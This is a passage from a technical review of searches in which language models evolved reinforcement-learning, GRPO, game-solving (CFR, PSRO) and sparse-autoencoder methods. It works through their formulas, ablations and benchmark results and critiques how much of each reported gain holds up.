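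The evidence against robust losses isn't conclusive either. *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (2022) reports that a Huber loss made learning much more stable when the update was redesigned around it. Four of the five PPO winners also adjust their thresholds during training, while Andrychowicz and colleagues tested fixed thresholds. The loss may be useful because of this adjustment.

Li and colleagues say that nobody had proposed a progress-dependent blend of the two critics for SAC. Cetin and Celiktutan had come very close in 2021. They started from the identity

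min(Q₁, Q₂) = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − ½ · |Q₁ − Q₂|

and replaced the ½ with a learned weight. In the policy loss, they then lowered this weight at the start of training and gradually removed the reduction, which takes the estimate from near the mean to near the minimum. They called this pessimism annealing. RLDiscover's blend acts mainly on the value target, but the winner for walker-walk also blends the critics in its policy loss. When Cetin and Celiktutan added annealing to their version of SAC, it helped only slightly, and on only two of three robot tasks. *Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) describes another precedent called TOP, which switches between optimistic and pessimistic estimates during training.

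Overall, the winners are variants and recombinations of known ideas. Li and colleagues agree that ingredients such as the Huber loss are not new, and claim novelty for the combinations and schedules. Their audit also shows that a program can score well even when parts of it are wrong or never run. In three of the four DQN winners, the comments present a new way to combine two critics as the main idea, but DQN has only one critic and that code never ran. The PPO winner for Hopper beat its baseline by 84% despite a sign error that penalizes varied actions, which the usual term rewards.

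### Transfer to other tasks

In RLDiscover's best held-out test, Li and colleagues retrained four winning SAC programs, each on eight locomotion tasks that had not been used in its search. They again compared the scores with those of their own SAC. The last column of the table instead compares the same scores with those of the unmodified open-source code.

| Program evolved on | Tasks above own SAC | Average change in score | Tasks above open-source SAC |
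|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 7 of 8 | +0.157 | 3 of 8 |
| walker-walk | 7 of 8 | +0.097 | 3 of 8 |
| quadruped-walk | 6 of 8 | +0.083 | 2 of 8 |
| Walker2d | 2 of 8 | −0.134 | 2 of 8 |

Three of the programs clearly carry over to new tasks, but they don't usually beat good open-source code. They ran inside the researchers' weaker implementation, so the last column doesn't measure what they would add to CleanRL. The program evolved on walker-walk, one of the simplest tasks, scored about 6,950 on Humanoid, while the two searches run directly on Humanoid ended at 5,281 and 5,644. Perhaps 50,000 steps are too few to tell good candidates from bad ones on such a difficult task.

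The Walker2d program changed its behavior after fixed numbers of training steps. Li and colleagues compared it with the quadruped program and concluded that, in programs that need to transfer, schedules should depend on the fraction of training completed, encoders should use fixed formulas rather than running statistics, and loss thresholds should adjust to the errors seen in training. The advice is plausible, but it comes from very few programs, and further searching later replaced the Walker2d program with a better one that this test did not include.

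## Variants of GRPO for training language models

RLDiscover evolved algorithms for simulated robots and small games. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, ran a similar search for variants of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that trains language models using rewards. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 63 variants, and the best one raised a combined score on mathematics benchmarks from 47.8 to 52.5. About 70% of that gain comes from solving five more problems on one exam. One of the two mechanisms the researchers highlight, analytic-variance scaling, is almost identical to a formula that GRPO already contained, so it probably didn't cause the improvement.

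### Comparing answers within a group

Here the policy is the language model, and an action is a whole answer to a problem. A checker program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. PPO would need a value estimate to turn these rewards into advantages, which for a language model usually means training a second large network. GRPO instead has the model answer each problem several times and compares the answers with one another. The advantage of answer i is

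Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where Rᵢ is its reward, μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO puts this advantage into PPO's limited update and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

Suppose the model answers a problem eight times and gets it right once. The mean reward μ is 0.125, the standard deviation σ is √(0.125 × 0.875) = 0.331, and the advantages are 2.65 for the right answer and −0.38 for each wrong one. If four of the eight answers are right, σ is 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1. GRPO therefore gives a right answer more than two and a half times as much weight in the first case as in the second. In general, with k right answers out of G, the advantage is √((G − k)/k) for a right answer and −√(k/(G − k)) for a wrong one.

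If all eight answers in a group are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call these groups silent. Using published solve rates for about 216,000 problems, they estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be silent.

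People had proposed many changes to GRPO before this search. Dr. GRPO stops dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, and DAPO discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes every named variant as GRPO with one or two parts swapped.

### How the search chooses what to build on

Xia and colleagues call their system POISE, a name that Oh, Shim and Jo (2026) also gave to an unrelated training method. POISE keeps an archive in which each entry holds a proposal, its code, its training records, its test scores and a written reflection on why it did well or badly. A round has four steps:

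1. The software picks three parents from the archive.
2. For each parent, Gemini reads its record, some contrasting entries and sometimes published papers. It writes several proposals, ranks them and keeps one.
3. Gemini turns the proposal into code, which may change the advantage, the loss or the penalties around it. Checks compare the code with the proposal, and Gemini gets a limited number of attempts to fix any mismatch.
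4. The software trains and tests a model with the new algorithm, and Gemini writes the reflection.

The checks in the third step could catch mistakes like the misplaced β in GPT-4's preference losses, which no score had revealed.

The rule for picking parents adds up four quantities: an algorithm's score, how it compares across the separate benchmarks, how much it differs from others, and a prediction of how good its descendants will be. The prediction comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, and the rule favors algorithms whose prospects are uncertain. The Gaussian process learns from algorithms that already have descendants, using the target

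y = average over the best descendants c of γ^depth · tanh( (U(c) − U(d)) / β )

where U is the search score, d is the parent, depth is the number of generations between them, and γ and β are constants. One variant, BN-GRPO, scored 44.2, and its grandchild scored 52.5. If γ were 0.9 and β were 5, that grandchild would contribute 0.81 × 0.93 = 0.75, close to the maximum of 1. A parent can therefore look valuable even though its own score is below GRPO's.

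Xia and colleagues looked back at 21 rounds to see whether this helped. In 11 of them, the parent that led to the best descendant was not the highest-scoring of the three. The highest-scoring parent led to the best descendant in the other ten, compared with about seven expected by chance, so the current score was somewhat informative. The researchers call this evidence retrospective, and they did not run a comparison search that simply kept the top scorers.

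### Five more problems out of 30

Every candidate trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 5,000 problems from the harder levels of a standard collection called MATH, with eight answers per problem. Xia and colleagues then tested it on six benchmarks. Two are the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American high-school competition with 30 problems a year. For these and for AMC, an easier competition, they used pass@32, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 32 attempts is right. On the other three, the model gave one answer per problem. The search score is

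Overall = 0.2 · (AIME24 + AIME25) + 0.15 · (AMC + MATH + Minerva + OlympiadBench)

The best variant, VM-AV-GRPO, raised the AIME25 score from 26.7% (8 problems solved) to 43.3% (13 problems). Each AIME problem is worth 0.67 points of Overall, so the five additional problems account for 3.3 points of the 4.6-point gain in Overall. On the three benchmarks with a single answer per problem, the scores changed by +1.2, −0.4 and −0.1 points.

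Pass@32 is sensitive to luck on hard problems. If a model gets a problem right one time in 50, it has a 48% chance of solving it in 32 attempts, so two tests of the same model can easily give different results. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, with eight attempts per problem, the same 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 18, 16 and 17 of the AIME25 problems in three tests that differed only in random seed. On the 2026 exam it solved 16, 17 and 20. A gain of five problems is larger than these differences, but it is the best result among many candidates, and Xia and colleagues report only one score for each.

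Average accuracy over many attempts is steadier. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO training runs with different seeds averaged 22.9%, 22.7% and 21.3% on AIME25 over 16 attempts per problem. *The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a human-designed variant, VEPO, on the same six benchmarks as POISE and reported both average accuracy and pass@32. VEPO adds a bonus for correct answers to which the model currently assigns low probability. Its average accuracy across the benchmarks was higher than GRPO's for both models trained, but its pass@32 results on individual benchmarks were mixed.

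The benchmarks that Xia and colleagues describe as held out were kept out of training but used in the search. The Overall score guided the choice of parents, and the reflections discussed AIME25 results, so Gemini had information about performance on that exam when it designed algorithms. Xia and colleagues then used the same score to select the best algorithm and reported it as their main result. The 2026 AIME would be a natural held-out test.

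Of the 63 variants, 24 scored above GRPO. The median score was 47.0, slightly below GRPO's 47.8. The worst variant, GCE-GRPO, scored 14.1 and solved no AIME problems. The comparison included no human-designed variants such as DAPO or Dr. GRPO.

### From GRPO to validity masking

The winner came four generations after GRPO. In the table, the AIME columns give the number of problems solved out of 30.

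| Algorithm | Main changes from its parent | AIME24 | AIME25 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Seed program | 15 | 8 | 47.8 |
| RF-GRPO | Caps on large advantages, graded rewards for format | 15 | 10 | 48.1 |
| BN-GRPO | One scale for the whole batch | 12 | 8 | 44.2 |
| AV-GRPO | "Analytic" variance, strict format penalty, lower entropy coefficient | 17 | 11 | 50.9 |
| VM-AV-GRPO | Invalid answers kept out of the averages, and other changes | 16 | 13 | 52.5 |

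BN-GRPO subtracts the group's average reward but divides by a single number for the whole batch. A right answer in a group with one success gets 1.75 times the weight of a right answer in an evenly split group, compared with 2.65 times under GRPO. Apart from the shared scale and a cap at 3, this is the Dr. GRPO advantage. Gemini concluded that the change had diluted the signal from rare successes. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) offers some support, finding that dividing by each group's own σ helps most on harder problems. But *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) found in a controlled comparison that the averages for GRPO and Dr. GRPO over eight benchmarks differed by only 0.01 points. BN-GRPO's drop may therefore have had another cause, such as its new handling of the entropy and drift penalties.

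AV-GRPO went back to scaling each group separately, but its strict penalty for badly formatted answers can give wrong answers a positive advantage. VM-AV-GRPO tries to fix this. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an invalid one −1, and a group has one right, four wrong and three invalid answers. The average reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation σ is 0.66, so each wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.38 and the model learns to repeat it. With plain right-or-wrong rewards, a wrong answer never scores above the average.

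VM-AV-GRPO calculates the average and the standard deviation from valid answers only. In the same group, μ becomes 0.2, σ becomes 0.4, and the advantages are +2 for the right answer and −0.5 for the wrong ones. Invalid answers get a fixed penalty. The published formula also smooths the average:

μ = (number of right answers + α) / (number of valid answers + α + β)

This resembles *BNPO* (2025), a human-designed method that scales right-or-wrong rewards using the Beta distribution, a standard way to model an unknown probability. Handling format and correctness separately also has precedents, such as *GDPO* (2026), which scales the two rewards separately before combining them. In the paper's tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to call software tools, GDPO's average accuracy over five runs was 32.8%, compared with 30.2% for GRPO. By the grades used here, VM-AV-GRPO is a recombination.

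Another branch of the search worked on silent groups. FA-GRPO gives every answer in an all-wrong group a fixed penalty, −0.5 if it is valid and −2 if it isn't, and it scored 49.9. Gemini wrote in its reflection that equal penalties push the model away from all its answers without pointing toward a better one. It then wrote DFR-GRPO, which compares the wrong answers with one another according to how uncertain the model was while writing them. DFR-GRPO scored lower, at 49.0, although the diagnosis sounds sensible. The smoothing in VM-AV-GRPO also penalizes valid wrong answers equally when the whole group is wrong. With α and β at 1, eight such answers give μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, so each gets −0.33.

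*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes a more theoretical approach to the same difficulty. It constructs a problem on which basic reinforcement learning makes the best answer extremely unlikely even while the average reward rises. Penalizing drift from the original model doesn't prevent this. The paper proves, for a simplified class of models, that measuring drift from a reference that is reset to the latest version of the model from time to time does. None of the variants that Xia and colleagues describe in detail resets the reference this way, and most of them adjust the advantage instead.

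### The analytic variance

AV-GRPO replaces GRPO's σ with what Gemini called an analytic standard deviation:

σ_analytic = √( average of R² − μ² )

GRPO's variance is the average of (R − μ)². Expanding the square gives the average of R², minus 2μ times the average of R, plus μ². Since the average of R is μ, this equals the average of R² minus μ², which is the analytic variance. The two are therefore equal for any rewards, not only zeros and ones. In the example with one right answer out of eight, both give 0.125 − 0.016 = 0.109, and the advantages are again 2.65 and −0.38.

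The remaining differences between the printed formulas are small. GRPO adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, while AV-GRPO replaces σ with a minimum, σ_min, whenever σ is smaller. With right-or-wrong rewards, the smallest nonzero σ in a group of eight is 0.331, so σ_min would have no effect unless it exceeded that. It could matter if the rewards also vary slightly with format. Some versions of GRPO use a slightly different standard deviation, which *SPPO* (2026) writes out. It is 7% larger for every group of eight, which acts much like a slightly lower learning rate.

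If the code follows the formulas in the paper, the scaling can't explain why AV-GRPO beat GRPO. Xia and colleagues write that the scaling lets rarer successes produce stronger updates. That is a change from BN-GRPO, but GRPO already did it. The code might differ from the formulas, and according to a catalogue entry by Scripps AI Enablement, Xia and colleagues had not released it when the preprint came out.

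### Too many changes at once

The 3.1-point gain from GRPO to AV-GRPO must then come from the minimum on σ, the format penalty, the lower entropy coefficient, something AV-GRPO kept from its parent algorithms, or chance. Xia and colleagues warn that the gain reflects several coordinated changes, though they still list analytic-variance scaling in their abstract as one of the mechanisms POISE discovered. VM-AV-GRPO then added validity masking, smoothing, a fixed penalty for invalid answers, a length adjustment for wrong answers and a controller that varies the entropy coefficient during training. Together these changes added 1.6 points, but nobody has tested them separately.

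Entropy is a plausible cause because pass@32 depends on the 32 attempts being different from one another. The entropy coefficient sets how strongly training rewards the model for keeping its next-word choices varied, so changing it could affect the AIME scores without making the model better at mathematics. Training with GRPO plus AV-GRPO's format penalty and entropy coefficient, but no other change, would test much of this. Xia and colleagues could have done this with the same setup and a few more training runs.

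Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with several algorithms, changing only the advantage and keeping the data and settings the same. On four benchmarks with open-ended answers, GRPO, Dr. GRPO, BNPO and DAPO all averaged between 29.7 and 30.3. The differences were larger on multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess. The small changes on POISE's three single-answer benchmarks fit this pattern.

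A search can also test its changes separately by changing one component per experiment. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes agents that do this while looking for good training recipes, including the choice of data and training method. In an ablation on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the full system scored 37.8 on a benchmark of such work, compared with 34.2 when the agents could change several things together. However, this approach may miss two changes that help only in combination, which is one reason RLDiscover has a second phase that edits several functions at once.

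### Asking for shorter answers

Xia and colleagues ran POISE a second time with an instruction to shorten the model's answers without losing accuracy. Six of the ten variants in this run made the answers shorter on average, and four of those six also scored above GRPO on Overall.

DACE-GRPO performed best, cutting the average answer from 474 words to 336 and raising Overall to 51.7. It rewards brevity only among right answers, and it multiplies that reward by the share of the group's answers that are right. If seven of eight are right, brevity gets seven times as much weight as when one is right. The weight on correctness falls as that share rises, so on hard problems the model learns mainly to be right.

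Less careful designs scored poorly. MCE-GRPO halved answer length but scored 45.2. DCBE-GRPO made answers a third longer and scored 27.8. Its length term also applied only to correct answers and weakened on hard problems, but Xia and colleagues say that this term alone does not explain the failure, because DCBE-GRPO also controlled entropy differently.

The instruction steered the search, since most variants changed answer length in the intended direction. More surprisingly, the best of ten variants scored within a point of the best of 63. Shorter answers may help this model, or scores may vary a lot between training runs.

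Xia and colleagues name three limits of their study. Each candidate needs a full training run, which restricted the number of candidates and the follow-up tests. The evidence comes from mathematics and a narrow range of models. Their explanations of why particular mechanisms work are hypotheses. No independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026.

### ASI-Evolve

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), also from March 2026, ran a second search that started from GRPO. The system was given ten papers on improvements to GRPO and ran for 300 rounds. It first used each candidate algorithm to train a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps, then tried the promising ones on a 14-billion-parameter model. The search score combined accuracy on mathematics benchmarks with a language model's rating of the algorithm.

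Ten algorithms beat GRPO in the first stage. Xu and colleagues report that three of them gave statistically significant improvements with the larger model in every domain tested, including mathematics, coding and finance. The best algorithm raised AIME24 accuracy from 20.0% to 31.7% and OlympiadBench accuracy from 45.9% to 51.0%. This is a stronger test than POISE's because the model was larger and some of the domains were not used in the first stage.

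For right-or-wrong rewards, one new part of an algorithm by Xu and colleagues is equivalent to Dr. GRPO's advantage, up to a constant factor. The algorithm compares each answer with every other answer in its group and averages tanh(R_A − R_B), where R_A and R_B are the two rewards. With right-or-wrong rewards, each comparison gives 0 or ±0.762. If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is 0.762 and each wrong answer gets −0.762/7 = −0.109. Each advantage is therefore 0.762 times the difference between the answer's reward and the average reward of the other seven. Bay and Yearick prove that subtracting the average of the other answers is the same as subtracting the whole group's average, as Dr. GRPO does, up to a constant factor that the learning rate can absorb.

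The same algorithm also adjusts PPO's limits according to the sign of the advantage and randomly ignores some of the words that would influence the update most. Any improvement over Dr. GRPO would have to come from these two parts, but Xu and colleagues did not compare the algorithm with Dr. GRPO.

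## Game-solving algorithms evolved and then simplified

Xia and colleagues changed several parts of GRPO at once and did not test them separately. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), a Google DeepMind team separate from the RLDiscover team, did test parts separately in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*. They studied VAD-CFR, an algorithm that AlphaEvolve wrote for solving games with hidden information. VAD-CFR came closer to perfect play than the existing algorithms on 15 of 18 games. But two of its most original-looking parts helped mainly on the four games that guided the search, and a shorter version did slightly better on the other 14.

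### Exploitability and regret

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move a third of the time can't lose on average. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses on average to an opponent who always plays paper. That opponent wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round.

Exploitability measures this weakness. Li and colleagues compute how much each player could gain by switching to the best reply to everyone else's strategy, then average these gains over the players. If both players favor rock as above, exploitability is 0.25. When exploitability is zero, no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

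Regret matching looks for an equilibrium through repeated play. The regret for an action is what the action would have earned minus what the player's actual mix of actions earned. The algorithm adds up the regrets over time and plays each action in proportion to its total, ignoring negative totals. Suppose a player starts with an even mix against the opponent who favors rock, and the opponent then switches to scissors:

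| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret in round 1 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Strategy in round 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Regret in round 2 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Total regret | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Strategy in round 3 | 67% | 8% | 25% |

In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy over all rounds approaches an equilibrium, even if each round's strategy keeps swinging back and forth.

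Poker adds hidden information. In Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards, a player who holds the queen doesn't know whether the opponent has the king or the jack. These two situations form one information set, so the player must use the same strategy in both. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) runs regret matching separately at every information set. It weights each regret by the probability that chance and the other players' choices would lead there, ignoring the player's own choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this lets the algorithm keep learning about situations that the player's current strategy rarely reaches. A faster version called CFR+ essentially solved two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 3 × 10¹⁷ states.

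### How people had already sped up CFR

Plain CFR counts every iteration equally, so an early mistake can affect its choices for a long time. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) gives the example of a choice between three actions with payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000. Choosing each with equal probability in the first iteration produces regrets of about 333,333 for the first two actions. The regret for the second action then grows relative to the first so slowly that CFR+ needs 471,407 iterations to choose the second every time. A version that gives later iterations more weight needs 970 iterations.

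Their algorithm, discounted CFR (DCFR), shrinks the old totals at each iteration t before adding the new regrets:

- It multiplies positive totals by t^α / (t^α + 1).
- It multiplies negative totals by t^β / (t^β + 1).
- It weights iteration t in the average strategy in proportion to t^γ.

The recommended settings are α = 1.5, β = 0 and γ = 2. With β at 0, every negative total halves at each iteration, so an action that once looked bad can be played again soon. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero. In the rock-paper-scissors example, it would reset scissors' total from −0.25 to 0 after round 1, so the total after round 2 would be 1 instead of 0.75.

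PCFR+ extends CFR+ by predicting that the next payoffs will resemble the latest ones and adjusting its strategy in advance. *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability* (2020), which introduced it, reports that PCFR+ beat earlier algorithms by orders of magnitude outside poker, while DCFR was faster on poker. The paper ends by asking whether PCFR+ and DCFR could be combined. Researchers had done this before AlphaEvolve tried, and a discounted version of PCFR+ was among the baselines for VAD-CFR.

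### Three classes to rewrite

AlphaEvolve started from CFR+, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the proposer, and could rewrite three Python classes:

- `RegretAccumulator` updates the total regrets.
- `PolicyFromRegretAccumulator` turns the totals into the next strategy.
- `PolicyAccumulator` builds the average strategy, which is the final output.

Each class can store information from one iteration to the next. CFR, CFR+, DCFR and PCFR+ all fit this interface, so the search could reach any of them by changing constants and a few lines. The search did not change how CFR walks through the game and computes regrets.

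The search score was exploitability after 1,000 iterations, averaged over four games: three-player Kuhn poker, two-player Leduc poker (a slightly larger toy poker), four-card Goofspiel (a bidding game), and Liar's Dice with five-sided dice. Because this is a plain average, a game with an exploitability of 0.01 affects the score far more than one at 0.0001. AlphaEvolve partly offset this by choosing each parent program using one of five scores at random, either the average or the result on one of the four games.

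The prompts also varied at random. A quarter asked for an unconventional modification, and a fifth told Gemini to simplify the code rather than add to it.

Li and colleagues chose the winning algorithm by its average on these four games and then ran it unchanged on 14 others. This is a cleaner held-out test than most of the earlier searches had. Many of the 14 are larger relatives of the training games, such as Leduc poker with three players, but Battleship and Blotto (a game about dividing troops among battlefields) are quite different. The number of information sets ranges from 2 to 347,810. The results also have no random variation, since the algorithm is deterministic and the researchers compute exploitability exactly.

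### What VAD-CFR does

The name stands for Volatility-Adaptive Discounted CFR. Its five main mechanisms are:

- **Volatility tracking.** The program keeps a running average of the size of recent regrets, divides it by 2 and caps the result at 1. This number, v, sets the discounts through α = 1.5 − 0.5v and β = −0.1 − 0.5v, so the program forgets faster when regrets are large.
- **Boosting.** It multiplies each new positive regret by 1.1.
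- **Asymmetric discounting.** It shrinks negative totals much faster than positive ones, as DCFR does.
- **Optimistic prediction.** It counts the latest regret again when choosing the next strategy. The extra weight is 1 at the start, at most 0.5 by iteration 100 and at most 0.1 by iteration 900.
- **Warm start.** It updates the regrets from the beginning but leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average strategy.

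The program also raises positive totals to the power 1.5 before turning them into probabilities, and never lets a total fall below −20.

VAD-CFR had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18 games. The baselines included DCFR, PCFR+ and a recent human-designed algorithm, HS-PCFR+(30), but not HS-DCFR(30). Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm designed both HS algorithms, and in *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules* they found that HS-DCFR(30) was more than ten times better than HS-PCFR+(30) on Leduc poker and six-sided Liar's Dice. They recommend it for large poker games. Several of the 18 games are of this kind, so HS-DCFR(30) might have beaten VAD-CFR on some of the 15.

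`PolicyAccumulator` has a factor that is meant to give more weight to iterations with large regrets, and another that gives them less. Together they would cut the weight of an iteration to about 61% of normal if its largest regret is 1. But the program also raises γ from 2 to 2.75 for that iteration, which multiplies its weight by about 143 at iteration 750. The iteration therefore counts about 88 times as much as one with almost no regret. Gemini's comments in the code explain that γ rises with volatility, but not that this outweighs the other two factors.

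### Removing the parts one at a time

Li and colleagues removed mechanisms from VAD-CFR to test which ones mattered. Volatility tracking and boosting clearly helped on the four training games but hardly at all on the 14 test games. Performance on the test games came from the warm start, asymmetric discounting and optimistic prediction.

Detecting this result required separate training and test games. All five mechanisms lowered exploitability on the training games, which is why they survived selection. An ablation on those games alone, the only kind that most of the earlier studies could have run, would have made all five look useful.

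The code suggests that volatility tracking might not carry over to other games, partly because it uses a fixed divisor of 2. If every stake in a game doubles, neither the best strategies nor the ones DCFR produces change. But VAD-CFR's regrets double, so it calculates a higher volatility and discounts differently. A divisor that suits the payoffs of four games may not suit those of others.

The other reason is that the program stores the running average as one number, which mostly reflects the last ten or so updates. If the program uses a single `RegretAccumulator` for the whole game, those updates come from different information sets, and the "volatility" at one of them depends on which others the program has just visited. That seems to be the case, because AOD-CFR, a variant from an earlier run, stores its running averages separately for each information set. Neither explanation has been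 tested directly, but the first would be easy to check by rescaling the payoffs of one game.

The researchers then wrote a simpler algorithm, WOP-CFR, from the parts that had held up. Compared with the full VAD-CFR, it scored +0.119 on the test games, which the search had not used, and −0.802 on the training games. A positive score means lower exploitability, so WOP-CFR was slightly better on the test games and much worse on the training games. The runs are deterministic, so random seeds can't explain the difference, but the choice of games can. A different set of 14 games might turn a gain as small as 0.119 into a loss, though the loss of 0.802 shows how closely VAD-CFR's extra mechanisms fitted the training games.

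The researchers had used the test games to help decide which parts to keep, so the games were no longer fully held out, and the +0.119 may slightly overstate WOP-CFR's performance. It is still good evidence that simplifying the algorithm did no harm, and the new version is shorter and easier to analyze.

### Is the 500-iteration warm start an insight?

Li and colleagues point out that the prompt never stated that each run would last 1,000 iterations, so Gemini could not have deliberately set the threshold at the halfway point. But selection could still have fit the threshold to the run length. If Gemini had proposed thresholds of 100, 500 and 2,000 in different candidates, the search would have favored whichever worked best at iteration 1,000, and a program with a threshold of 2,000 would have had no average strategy at all. Alternatively, 500 may just be a round number that Gemini tends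 to produce. Three of the schedules in AOD-CFR, which has no warm start, also run for exactly 500 iterations.

The threshold's effect depends on how many iterations are run. With DCFR's weights of t², the first 500 iterations make up about 12.5% of the average after 1,000 iterations, so removing them can matter. After 10,000 iterations they make up about 0.01%, and the warm start does almost nothing. If someone stops VAD-CFR at iteration 400, it has no average strategy. This is a practical drawback, because Brown and Sandholm note that users usually stop after 100 to 1,000 iterations.

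Li and colleagues report results for CFR only at 1,000 iterations, so they can't separate the two possibilities. Running WOP-CFR for 300 and 10,000 iterations with several thresholds would separate them. The general idea that early strategies are poor and should count for little has independent support from Zhang and colleagues, who arrived at it by hand. Their schedule lowers γ gradually from 30 to 25, which gives the first half of a 1,000-iteration run less than a hundred-millionth of the total weight. The schedule scales with the length of the run, and it still outperformed earlier algorithms when they tested it at 10,000 iterations. A fixed cutoff at 500 doesn't adjust in this way. Most likely, the search found a sound principle and a cutoff that suits one run length.

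### Known, exaggerated or new

The surviving parts all have precedents in the literature on CFR:

| Part | Closest precedent | Version in VAD-CFR | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start | The averaging delay in CFR+ | Leaves out the first 500 of 1,000 iterations | Known, exaggerated |
| Asymmetric discounting | DCFR, with β = 0 | β between −0.1 and −0.6 | Known, somewhat exaggerated |
| Optimistic prediction | PCFR+, with a constant prediction | The prediction fades as the run goes on | Known, with a possibly new schedule |

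The warm start was already in the original description of the search's seed program, although Li and colleagues call it perhaps the most interesting discovery and write that standard CFR variants begin averaging immediately. *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (Tammelin, 2014) weights iteration T by max(T − d, 0), where d is a delay that the user chooses. One of its graphs compares ordinary averaging with averaging that starts after iteration 250. VAD-CFR doubles that delay to 500 iterations and then uses steeper weights.

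VAD-CFR's asymmetric discounting differs from DCFR's only in degree. At iteration 100, DCFR multiplies a negative total by 0.5, while VAD-CFR multiplies it by 0.39 when volatility is low and by 0.06 when it is high. The earlier, human-designed HS-DCFR multiplies it by about 0.004. Negative values of β also have a drawback that a score based on iterations doesn't capture. Brown and Sandholm explain that these values keep the totals of bad actions close to zero, which interferes with pruning, a technique that skips actions with very negative totals. In some games, pruning cuts computation more than tenfold.

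The fading prediction is the part of VAD-CFR with the best claim to novelty. Brown and Sandholm tried counting the latest regret twice in DCFR throughout the run, and it did worse than plain DCFR on all their poker tests. VAD-CFR starts with the same double counting and phases it out, which could keep an early benefit and avoid later harm. Neither DCFR nor PCFR+ does this. But the fading is a schedule for a known mechanism, so by the grades used here VAD-CFR is a recombination with an adjusted part.

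Volatility tracking and boosting failed to transfer, and they look less like anything in DCFR or PCFR+ than the other mechanisms do. A search scores algorithms only on its training games, so an unfamiliar mechanism can survive by fitting those games closely. The familiar mechanisms had already worked on many games before Gemini used them.

### Evolving a population of strategies

The same study applied AlphaEvolve to policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method for games that are too large for CFR to traverse in full. PSRO keeps a population of complete strategies for each player. In each round, it evaluates every strategy against every other, and a component called the meta-strategy solver chooses a mix of them. PSRO then computes the best reply to that mix and adds it to the population.

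The choice of mix affects which strategy PSRO adds next. Suppose the population for rock-paper-scissors contains only rock and paper. The best reply to an even mix of the two is paper, which PSRO already has. The equilibrium of the game restricted to rock and paper is to play only paper, since paper beats rock. The best reply to that is scissors, which completes the population. In other games, a more even mix works better early on because it leads to more varied replies.

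AlphaEvolve could rewrite two solvers, one that chooses the mix for training and one that chooses the final mix for evaluation. The resulting algorithm, SHOR-PSRO (Smoothed Hybrid Optimistic Regret), blends two mixes:

σ = (1 − λ) · σ_regret + λ · σ_best

Here σ_regret comes from a version of regret matching with prediction, and σ_best puts most of its weight on the strategies that currently earn the most. In training, λ falls from 0.3 to 0.05 over the first 75 rounds, and a small bonus for rarely chosen strategies shrinks along with it. The evaluation solver keeps λ at 0.01. The first version of the paper reported that SHOR-PSRO, which recombines familiar ingredients, matched or beat the existing solvers on 8 of 11 games.

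The researchers simplified this algorithm too, into PM-PSRO, and compared both versions with established solvers on games with random payoffs, three to five players and 20 to 100 actions per player. They used 1,000 games for each setting. SHOR-PSRO and PM-PSRO both reached lower exploitability than every established solver, and the gap grew during the runs. PM-PSRO improved more slowly for about the first five rounds, but by the middle of the run it matched or overtook SHOR-PSRO in the larger settings.

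This test also addresses the fixed-horizon problem, which the CFR experiments leave open. The search scored PSRO programs after 100 rounds, but each run on the random games had as many rounds as the game had actions. SHOR-PSRO still beat the established solvers in 20-round runs, which ended about a quarter of the way through its 75-round schedule.

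## Claude's search for better sparse autoencoders

The searches described so far produced ways to train agents and language models or to solve games. In March 2026 the interpretability researcher David Chanin ran a similar search on a decomposition method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). His post *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked for about two days, with occasional guidance, on a benchmark of artificial data. Claude raised an SAE's score for detecting features from 0.88 to 0.97, the level of a classifier trained on the correct answers. Two of the five changes behind the gain came from papers that Claude found on its own. But the benefit for SAEs on real language models is unproven, and the most interesting change seems to fail there at the setting Claude chose.

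### Data with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so researchers can't check directly whether an SAE has found them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides synthetic data whose true features are known. Its standard model has 16,384 features, each a fixed direction in a 768-dimensional space. To make each data vector, the software picks about 34 active features, scales each one's direction by a strength, and adds the results. The SAE receives only these vectors, and the true features are used to score it.

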